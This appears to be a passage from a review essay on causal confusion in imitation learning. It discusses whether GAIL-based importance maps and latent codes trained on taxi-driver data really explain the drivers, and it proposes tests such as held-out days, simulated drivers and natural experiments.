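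Later methods make the same trade. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) hides random image features while training a robot policy, then searches for the selection that earns the most reward. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, vary the system's starting state, without using rewards or asking the expert questions. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never hides a feature that influences the expert. They applied it to behaviour cloning on two simple control tasks. For a cab looking for passengers, a researcher can vary the starting location but not the number of passengers waiting in the city.

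### Does GAIL avoid the problem?

De Haan and colleagues also trained GAIL on Hopper with and without the planted clue. The two learning curves didn't differ significantly, and they conclude that causal confusion is not an issue with GAIL. But GAIL needed about 1,500 runs, and it never did better than chance on the Atari games.

The result makes sense for clues that the expert's own actions produce, because GAIL lets the imitator act during training. An imitator that brakes only when its brake light is already on will never start braking, so its runs will look unlike the expert's and the discriminator will penalise them.

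One cab's choices hardly affect pickups and waiting times, and a simulator built from the recordings gives imitators A and B the same correlated maps as the driver, so neither imitator enters a state that would reveal which features it uses. GAIL's advantage on Hopper is therefore no reason to trust the importance scores in xGAIL. Similar rewards with and without the clue are also weaker evidence than a direct check of which features the imitator used, and the comparison doesn't include such a check.

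This may also be why history helped in TrajGAIL and hurt in the driving experiment. TrajGAIL is trained on journeys it generates, so if it merely repeated its last move, the error would soon become apparent.

### What importance maps and codes are good for

Importance maps are still useful, because a dependence that the expert can't have had is enough to reject the imitator. If a map of the braking imitator highlighted the dashboard, an engineer would know that something was wrong without any theory of why the driver brakes. A map that highlighted the pedestrian would be what one hopes to see, but it wouldn't be enough to accept the imitator.

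Maps can also suggest hypotheses that researchers might not have thought of otherwise. For example, xGAIL led to the surprising idea that taxi drivers avoid fast traffic. Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps in this exploratory way. Latent codes can be used similarly. Burn-InfoGAIL's codes agree only modestly with the true styles, but they still give a researcher some groups of drivers to investigate.

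The shared dependence matters little for forecasting where cabs will go on an ordinary Friday, because A and B do that equally well. It matters more for planning changes, and Pan and colleagues hope that planners will use such models to design better roads and transit routes. If the city opens a taxi rank that doubles the pickups and shortens the waits, A predicts that drivers will come, and B predicts that they will stay away. The planner therefore needs to know which feature the drivers respond to.

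Most of the literature on explaining trained agents doesn't address whether an explanation of the imitator also holds for the expert. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, sorts more than 250 papers by whether they explain an agent's policy, a sequence of its interactions or a single action. None of these categories covers explanations of the expert an agent learned from.

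### Tests that could settle the matter

To test the behavioural match, a researcher would hold back some of a driver's days and compare the imitator's action probabilities with what the driver did on those days. The baseline should be a simple model that uses only the place and the hour. Without it, a high score may only reflect the fact that drivers have routines. The researcher should also break the result down by state, since an average can hide a reversal in the very state that someone wants to explain.

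Simulated drivers would test all three links at once. One could write a program that heads for the most pickups and ignores waiting times, let it drive through the recorded maps, train GAIL on its journeys and run SpatialRISE on the imitator. A second program would follow waiting times instead. If the importance maps were much the same for both programs, or changed with the random starting weights, the method could not distinguish the two kinds of driver on such data. INTERPOLE passed a similar test with its simulated doctor. Success would show that the method can work, but not that real drivers follow either rule.

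Learning about real drivers requires cases that break the correlation between pickups and waits. A researcher could show drivers pairs of maps on a screen, one with many pickups and short waits and one with the reverse, and ask where they would go. These choices have no consequences for the driver, so events in the city would be better evidence, such as a strike that empties the station or a new taxi rank that shortens the queue at a nearby one. Saulières notes that explanations of this kind, which describe what would have to be different, are still under-represented, even for trained agents.

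Interviews take the fewest resources of the tests but are the easiest to misread, because drivers may describe the rule they would like to follow. They are useful because they can reveal factors missing from the recordings. The clinician who rejected INTERPOLE's account of an MRI scan, for example, gave a purpose that the model could not represent. If a driver mentions football matches, the researcher can add match times to the state and test on the held-out days whether they improve the predictions.
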